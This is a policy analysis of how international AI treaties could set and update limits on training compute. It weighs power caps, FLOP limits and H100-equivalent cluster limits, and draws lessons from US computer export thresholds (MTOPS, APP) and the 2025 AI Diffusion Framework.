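The most detailed of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to large training runs, but people could keep using existing models. The agreement would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

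Scher and colleagues chose to limit operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. MIRI adds in a post explaining the thresholds that regulators can enforce a limit on operations before a dangerous model exists.

The draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 FP4 operations therefore counts as 10^24, whereas a bit-weighted rule would count it as a quarter of that. If equivalence is proportional to bit length, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the limit.

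**Chip clusters.** The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits or a TPP of 15,840. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between their servers.

The two definitions agree for an H100 but not for newer chips. An owner could keep six B300s or three Rubins without monitoring if chips are counted by 16-bit speed, but only four B300s or one Rubin if they are counted by TPP, using each chip's highest value as US export rules do. Scher and colleagues measure a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips, which suggests that TPP would decide such cases, but a treaty would have to specify this.

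The cluster limit is meant to make the limits on operations enforceable. At 50% utilization in FP8, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. But a cluster this small is easy to hide, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor the limit reliably.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director can change the limits on operations or cluster size immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits, but its council has 15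 countries and can decide by majority, so no single country could block a change. Neither draft has a formula for updating the thresholds.

### What better chips do to each limit

The table below shows how four possible treaty limits would apply to a developer that replaced H100s training in FP8 with Rubins training in FP4. It assumes a 90-day training run and uses the same assumptions about power and delivered speed as the 100 MW site.

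| Limit | Power with H100s (MW) | Power with Rubins (MW) | Training FLOP with H100s | Training FLOP with Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 20 | 20 | 5.1–6.3 × 10^25 | 1.0–2.0 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 chips | 16 | 35 | 4.0–4.9 × 10^25 | 1.8–3.5 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, by TPP | 16 | 4 | 4.0–4.9 × 10^25 | 2.1–3.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2–3.9 | 1.0–1.9 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The power limit lets training compute roughly double or triple. A limit on the number of chips lets it grow even faster, because each new chip does more work partly by drawing more power. None of the four proposals limits clusters by the number of chips, but Scher and colleagues would let the council cap annual chip production at a level that covers replacements and modest growth. If that cap counted chips, a Rubin would use the same quota as an H100 but supply several times the compute. A production cap should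 therefore count H100-equivalents.

A treaty limit set in H100-equivalents keeps training compute roughly steady across chip generations. A developer using Rubins does somewhat less training than with H100s, because TPP counts the chip's short formats for more than they contribute in real training runs. If the treaty measured H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed instead, the Rubins would do at least slightly more training than the H100s, and at most twice as much. The power needed falls to 4 MW by TPP and 9 MW by 16-bit speed, both below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find data centers.

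A FLOP limit stays equally strict as chips improve, but violations get harder to detect. Breaking a 10^25 FLOP limit in 90 days took a site of more than 3 MW with H100s and may take only 1 MW with Rubins. Inspectors would also have to know how long the run lasted and what the chips were doing.

### The case for a power limit

Outsiders need less help from the owner to check a power limit than to check the other limits. Satellite images can show large sites, and a meter at the site boundary can record the load without access to the chips or the software. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include power monitoring as a way to find hidden data centers, though none uses power as the limit.

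A power limit also applies to any chip, so negotiators don't have to agree on which ones count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and leave the exact definition to an annex. A power limit would cover a new Huawei chip from its first day, even if the chip used a number format that nobody had used before.

The number of H100-equivalents in a chip depends on the numerical format, and manufacturers can design chips around whichever format a rule uses. A megawatt means the same thing for every chip, so companies would find it hard to redefine, but negotiators still have to specify whether they mean capacity, peak draw or average draw. The US Senate bill deals with this by counting a site if either its rated capacity or its peak load is above 20 MW.

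Another advantage is that a power limit covers everything a data center does. The limits on training FLOP don't restrict how many copies of a finished model a company can run. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. A power limit would restrict both, and inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart.

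### Objections to it

That breadth is also a serious drawback, because a power limit low enough to prevent dangerous training would also shut down many services that run existing AI models. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using these models, and their draft lets large data centers run them as long as inspectors can verify the work. Governments that want to restrict AI as a whole might accept the shutdowns, but those worried only about new models would give up a lot for little benefit.

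A power limit restricts how fast a site can compute, but not its total computation. With 20 MW of H100s, a developer training in FP8 could reach Scher and colleagues' 10^24-operation limit in less than two days. With 1 MW, it would take about a month. To match their cluster limit of 16 H100s, a power limit would have to be about 25 kW, or 1/800 of the 20 MW in the American bills. A great many ordinary businesses draw that much. Power is therefore a plausible unit only for a treaty that allows fairly large training runs.

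Many large electricity users also have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The Senate bill's rack and cooling conditions are one way to exclude such sites, but they bring back the problem of defining AI hardware. An owner could put a single air-cooled B300 server in each rack, so that each rack drew only 14.5 kW. The bill's "at scale" test would still cover that site, but a treaty that relied only on power and rack density would miss it.

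Developers could also split a training run among several sites that are each below the limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspectors would have to check small data centers too. The US Senate bill combines sites with a common owner if they are adjacent "or otherwise connected", which might or might not cover sites in two cities linked by a fiber-optic cable. A limit on the national total would remove the incentive to split, but someone would have to find and measure all the small sites.

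The best-known objection to a power limit is that it loosens over time as hardware becomes more energy-efficient. Supporters can reply that a FLOP limit loosens too, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Both limits would therefore need revising, but a power limit would have to fall faster to stay equally strict. If efficiency also rose 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about four each year.

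A power limit would also favor countries with access to the most efficient chips, and giving other countries larger allowances would again require checking which chips they use.

### Power as the trigger, compute as the limit

A treaty could instead use power to decide which sites to inspect, and compute to decide what is legal. For example:

1. Each country declares every data center above a certain power, such as 10 MW.
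2. Other countries look for undeclared ones using satellite images and electricity data.
3. Inspectors visit the declared sites and any suspicious ones, and record which chips they hold.
4. The treaty limits the training FLOP, and inspectors monitor how the owners use the chips.

Harack and colleagues support this use of electricity data. They say a site's total power draw reveals very little about what it is computing but can help expose data centers that a country failed to declare. In this design, failing to declare a large site would itself be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what its chips had done.

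Power estimates don't have to be very accurate to justify an inspection. Suppose analysts estimate from satellite images that an undeclared site draws 12 MW, and their estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4. The true figure is then probably between about 9 and 17 MW. That range is too wide to prove that a country broke a 10 MW limit, but it is a good enough reason to send inspectors, because if the site turns out to be a paper mill, they have only made an unnecessary visit.

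Countries may object less than expected to having their data centers inspected. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through one would learn little beyond its layout, equipment and connections, which the inspection is meant to check anyway. They worry more about the number of chips, since inspectors couldn't repeatedly examine millions of them in detail. They suggest one full inspection of each site, followed by random visits and checks when the owner changes equipment or another country raises a suspicion. Checks after equipment changes would catch a refit that satellites miss, provided the owner reports it or monitoring reveals it.

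A map of a country's electricity grid would be useful to an enemy, so governments may refuse to share it. Harack and colleagues suggest that a secure computer system could compare one country's declarations with another's estimates without showing either side the other's data. But they warn that a country could choose its questions to learn more than the treaty was meant to reveal.

Monitoring how owners use the chips is the hardest step. Scher and colleagues list inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating a sample of the declared work to see if the results match. The technical body they propose could also restrict the chips' numerical precision, to separate AI from other work. If it still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. A power meter would be very useful for checking this, because it can show that chips are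 idle much more easily than it can show what they are computing.

Whether a 10 MW trigger works depends on how low the compute limit is. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that in 90 days would take 100 to 190 MW, even with Rubin chips running in FP4. A developer that took a whole year would still need 25 to 47 MW, enough for a satellite to detect if the run used one site. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a developer with H100s could exceed in 90 days on less than 0.4 MW. A 10 MW trigger would miss that site, so inspectors would have to find it through chip sales, whistleblowers or spies.

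## Keeping a threshold current as hardware improves

To hold training compute steady, a power limit has to fall as hardware becomes more efficient. Calculating the new limit is simple, but measuring the efficiency isn't, and each cut forces owners to replace chips or switch some off.

### How fast the cap has to fall

Suppose a treaty starts with a cap of P(0) megawatts, and delivered FLOP per joule grows by a factor of G(t) over t years. The cap that still allows the same training compute is

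P(t) = P(0) ÷ G(t)

If G(t) grows 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, it equals 1.34^t and the cap falls by about a quarter each year. A 100 MW cap would fall to 75 MW after one year, then to 56, 42, 31 and 23 MW over the next four. The table gives the five-year result for all three published trends. Its last column also assumes one switch to a shorter number format that delivers 1.5 times as many operations per joule.

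| Efficiency trend | Gain after five years | Cap (MW) | Cap with one precision step (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 3.2 | 31.5 | 21.0 |
| 34% a year | 4.3 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| 40% a year | 5.4 | 18.6 | 12.4 |

The two gains multiply because each trend compares chips in one fixed number format. The move to lower precision cuts the cap by a third whenever it happens. If it happened in the second year, an owner who had planned for 56 MW would be limited to 37 MW.

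These trends describe peak rates, but G(t) should measure delivered operations. To see how much that matters, suppose a treaty had set a 100 MW cap in 2022, when the H100 came out, and lowered it along the 34% trend. The cap would now be 31 MW. Using the earlier estimates for a 100 MW site, the compute it allows depends heavily on what the owner did in the meantime:

| Change at the site, 2022–2026 | Gain in delivered FLOP per joule | Compute under the cap, relative to 2022 |
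|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| H100s to Rubins, both in BF16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| H100s in FP8 to Rubins in FP4 | 2.0–3.1 | 0.6–1.0 |
| H100s in BF16 to Rubins in FP4 | 2.7–5.1 | 0.8–1.6 |

So the trend would have been about right for an owner who changed both chips and number format, but much too severe for one who kept training in 16 bits. Negotiators would also have had to decide whether to start from BF16 or FP8.

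### Four ways to set the next cap

A treaty could set the cuts to the threshold in advance, tie them to the best chip on the market, adjust each site's cap to the hardware its owner declares, or leave the decision to a technical body that meets every year or two.

| Method | Who bears the error | What it rewards | What inspectors must verify | Effect on states with weaker chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
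| Fixed schedule | Owners if chips improve slowly, and those who wanted the limit if they improve fast | Beating the schedule | Power | They lose compute unless their chips keep pace |
| Best chip | Anyone who can't get that chip | Overstating its power, or keeping it secret | Power and one chip's efficiency | They lose compute when a rival's chips improve |
| Declared hardware | Whichever side the conversion table gets wrong | Declaring older chips or longer formats | Chips and formats at every site | They get more megawatts |
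| Periodic review | The side that delay hurts | Lobbying and withholding data | Power, plus whatever the reviewers need | It depends on the votes |

Enforcing a **fixed schedule** requires only the date and a power meter reading. Owners know years ahead how much power they can use, and nobody has to reveal which chips a site contains. But a small mistake in the rate compounds. If the schedule assumes efficiency grows 26% a year and it actually grows 40%, the cap allows 1.7 times the original compute after five years. If those rates are reversed, the cap allows only 59% of the original compute. If a country's newest chips do no more training per megawatt than its old ones, as may be true of Huawei's chips, a 34% schedule would cut its compute by more than three-quarters in five years.

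**An index based on the best chip** adjusts automatically when progress speeds up or slows down, but it has to specify the number format used to measure performance. The table below shows what the cap would be if it had started at 100 MW with the H100 and been adjusted for changes in NVIDIA's peak FLOP per joule.

| Format used in the index | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
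| BF16 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| FP8 | 100 | 64 | 29 |
| Each chip's fastest format | 100 | 32 | 15 |

Peak rates overstate the benefit of FP4. An owner who moved from H100s in FP8 to Rubins in FP4 would need 32 to 49 MW to do the same amount of training, so the last row would cut that owner's compute by more than half.

The cap also depends on the manufacturer's power rating. Rubin's BF16 cap is 64 MW if the index uses the chip's 1,800 W setting and 81 MW if it uses the 2,300 W setting. A treaty would have to say which chips are eligible, so that an efficient but slow chip such as Meta's MTIA doesn't set the cap for large training runs.

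**Adjusting the cap to declared hardware** avoids punishing owners for chips they don't have. The treaty sets a limit on delivered FLOP/s, and a conversion table translates it into megawatts for each chip and format. Suppose the limit is 2.5 × 10^19 delivered FLOP/s, which is what 100 MW of H100s can do in BF16:

| Declared hardware | Allowed power (MW) |
|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 180 |
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 125–167 |
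| H100, BF16 | 100 |
| H100, FP8 | 61–76 |
| B300, FP8 | 38–47 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 20–37 |

For a site with several kinds of chip, inspectors would divide the power each kind uses by the power allowed for that kind, then add up the results. The total must not exceed 1. If the treaty settled on 25 MW for Rubin, a site with 50 MW of H100s in BF16 and 10 MW of Rubins would comply, with a total of 50/100 + 10/25 = 0.9.

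Negotiators would have to agree on a figure within each range. Each state would want the highest figure for its own chips, and for Rubin the top of the range is almost twice the bottom. A larger problem is that inspectors can't check the limit with a power meter alone, because it is a compute limit expressed in watts. An owner who declared 910Cs and installed Rubins could exceed the limit three to nine times over without drawing any extra power.

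Periodic review can deal with surprises that no formula anticipates, but the compute allowed under a cap grows between reviews. If efficiency grows 34% a year and reviewers meet every two years, that compute grows 1.8-fold before each correction. Basing each cap on the efficiency expected midway between reviews keeps the error within about a third either way. But the evidence for that estimate may arrive late. NVIDIA published its first long FP4 training run in 2025, and a year later test results for the gain over FP8 still ranged from 10% to 40%.

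The draft treaties from MIRI and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both rely on review to keep their limits current. Notes on the website If Anyone Builds It say that the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, and that the treaty's agency would reassess the definition and change it as needed. If reviewers can't agree, the old limit stays in force, and a fixed power limit allows more compute each year as hardware improves. It would probably be better to lower the limit automatically on a fixed schedule, which a technical body could speed up or slow down. The limit would then keep falling at the agreed rate even if that body deadlocked.

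### Finding out which chips and formats a site uses

Any method other than a fixed schedule needs data that a power meter can't supply. For declared hardware, inspectors have to know which chips are on the site, whether they stay there and how the owner uses them.

Inspectors can count the chips on a first visit and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, because few companies make them. Servers around the world could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. If a reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 km from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone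 who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

Chips outside large sites are harder to track. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It ask states to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They do not call for a formal register of every chip and sale, because few chips should be unaccounted for once states have cataloged their clusters.

A registry can cover what the chips do as well as where they are. The owner lists every job, inspectors verify the list, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This works only if the list is nearly complete. A 100 MW site with 45,000 B300s has 97 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verified 90 million of them, the other 7 million could still supply more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of FP8 training, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

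To check a declared job, inspectors could repeat part of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. This would reveal the number format and could also provide the missing conversion factor from energy to operations. Suppose the repeated part performs 6 × 10^11 operations per joule, after allowing for cooling and stoppages. A site that drew 100 MW for 90 days used 7.8 × 10^14 joules, so it could have performed about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. If the owner declared only 3 × 10^26, inspectors would ask the owner to account for the difference.

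The method isn't ready. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems that directly affect it: predicting the best utilization and power draw for a given job, and detecting code written to defeat a partial rerun of the job. They also suggest intercepting the data that chips exchange and comparing it with the declared job, which would give inspectors a separate check.

Another approach is to restrict the chips so that inspectors have less to find out. If a lock reliably kept a site's chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the conversion table would need only one row for each chip. A limit on clock speed is less useful under a power cap, since slower chips usually do more work per joule and the owner can add more of them. With such a limit, the table would have to use each chip's efficiency at its locked speed.

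A treaty could set a separate, looser power cap for sites whose network links are too slow for large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside links could carry a finished model's input and output text, but not the gradients that chips must exchange in a large training run.

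Physical inspection can begin as soon as states allow it, but the technical measures will take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* estimate that robust security features built into chips will take two to five years to develop, plus time to make or retrofit the chips.

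### The computer limits that rose a thousandfold

The United States has already tried to keep a computing threshold current. From 1991 to 2006, it rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a license to sell computers above a certain rating to countries such as China, India and Russia. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that MTOPS measured raw speed, not performance on a given application. MTOPS was therefore a peak rate, with the same weakness as the peak rates of AI chips.

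| Date | Limit for countries such as China, India and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 (previously 85,000) |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, or 73% a year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. Revisions also became more frequent, since Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, counted the February 2000 revision as the fourth, so the last three came within two years.

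Officials raised the limit to control only the most powerful computers while leaving ordinary ones uncontrolled. In effect, they tied it to the most powerful mass-market computer they expected soon. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that buyers could already link uncontrolled computers into clusters rated at about 70,000.

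The increase to 190,000 followed a letter from an industry group. The government told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. These servers came close to the 190,000 rating. GAO contacted all ten manufacturers and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it. The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with a formal study, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources.

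Congress had also required an assessment of military uses and national security. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own needs.

The Commerce Department insisted that its review was thorough. The State Department admitted gaps in the justification but argued that clustering had made the controls ineffective anyway. GAO had made a similar argument about clustering in 2000, but it now cited a Defense Department analysis that found clusters less capable than a single powerful machine. GAO's evidence that the forecast was wrong is stronger than its case for keeping the old limit.

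The main lesson for a power cap is that an index based on future hardware depends on forecasts from the companies that sell that hardware. Computer makers wanted a higher export limit and predicted rapid progress. Chipmakers whose customers faced a falling power cap would have an incentive to predict slow progress, so reviewers should use measurements of chips already on sale. The United States also raised its limit alone. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated such controls, stayed at 28,000.

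### A new unit for an old limit

MTOPS also became outdated as a unit. By 2000, government and industry experts considered it invalid, partly because it depended so heavily on clock speed, but it was not replaced until more than five years later. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law, which is a good reason not to write a unit of computing power into a treaty's main text.

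The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives a reason for replacing MTOPS that resembles today's problem with FP8 and FP4. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at because multimedia software used them. The metric therefore overstated those processors' ability to do scientific calculations by up to a factor of two.

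The new unit, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. These weights roughly corrected for utilization, the share of its peak rate that each type reached in practice. The limit became 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second.

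The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that a performance rating should be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and should give a single number for each computer. APP met those requirements, but any processor without 64-bit arithmetic scored zero, however fast it was, so a chip built only for FP8 and FP4 would have escaped the limit. Officials later needed another unit, TPP, for AI chips.

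Identical chips could also get very different APP scores depending on how they were connected. In one of the guide's examples, a supercomputer with 1,024 AMD processors on its maker's own network scored about 1.6 and needed an export license for some countries. A cluster linked by ordinary Ethernet scored only as much as its fastest server, so thousands of servers with four similar processors each would score just 0.006. The same rule applied to InfiniBand, a type of network that many AI clusters now use.

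Some of the guide's rules would suit a conversion table for AI chips. Exporters had to rate a computer with several modes in its fastest one. If only the manufacturer could unlock extra speed, exporters rated the computer as shipped and recalculated after the unlock. Applied to number formats, these rules would mean rating a B300 in FP4 unless FP4 had a lock that the chip's owner couldn't remove.

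Officials converted each old limit into the new unit, APP, by finding a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the limit, calculating that chip's APP and rounding up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, for example, corresponded to Intel's 386 processor. But they had not always updated related limits together. One rule exempted computers up to 500 MTOPS from a special review of license applications. The exemption lost its purpose in 1998, when the main limit passed 500 MTOPS. The Bureau admits that the exemption figure was "repeatedly overlooked" in later revisions. A treaty with several thresholds should tie them all to one index.

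The new limit also needed updating. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, and the President's report on the change went to Congress 14 months later, in February 2011. An AI power cap that follows the 34% trend should fall by almost 30% in that time.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped exports of AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) and raised the caps on a yearly schedule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

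The caps were meant to let the world's computing power grow. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" while keeping the technology from hostile countries. Rising caps suited both aims because they let other countries keep buying American chips at a controlled pace.

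A cap in TPP doesn't have to fall as chips become more efficient. A cap of 1 billion TPP would cover about 63,000 H100s, which need 99 MW, or 7,100 Rubins, which need 25 MW. The same cap covers fewer chips and less electricity as hardware improves, so officials can decide separately how much total computing power to allow each year.

Nobody found out whether the yearly steps were the right size, because most of the rule's requirements were never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days before most of them applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau, by then under the Trump administration, told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on May 15. The Bureau also promised to withdraw the rule formally and replace it.

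Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had advised companies to prepare, because many agencies had helped write the rule and the new administration would share some of its aims. The advice was reasonable, but the caps were still dropped. A published schedule spares officials from arguing over every change, but it lasts only as long as governments support it. A treaty could be harder to abandon than this rule, which one administration issued in its last days and the next could decline to enforce.

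### Sales are easier to index than sites

Both precedents regulated sales. An export application names the chip and the quantity, so before the hardware leaves the country, officials learn two of the facts needed for a conversion table. They don't need to know which number format the buyer will use, because they can rate the chip in its fastest format.

Export officials learn much less after the sale. American officials were supposed to visit exported computers to check that buyers were using them as agreed, but the Chinese government decided when the visits took place. By January 2002, more than 700 checks were outstanding. A power cap that depends on declared hardware would need such visits throughout the life of every site, including after each refit.

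Because the MTOPS limit applied to sales, changing it also didn't force anyone to switch off a computer they had already bought, and each increase gave manufacturers more customers. A falling power cap, by contrast, would restrict equipment already in use. Under the 34% schedule, an owner who filled a 100 MW site with new chips would have to replace them or turn off a quarter of them within a year, and more than half within three.
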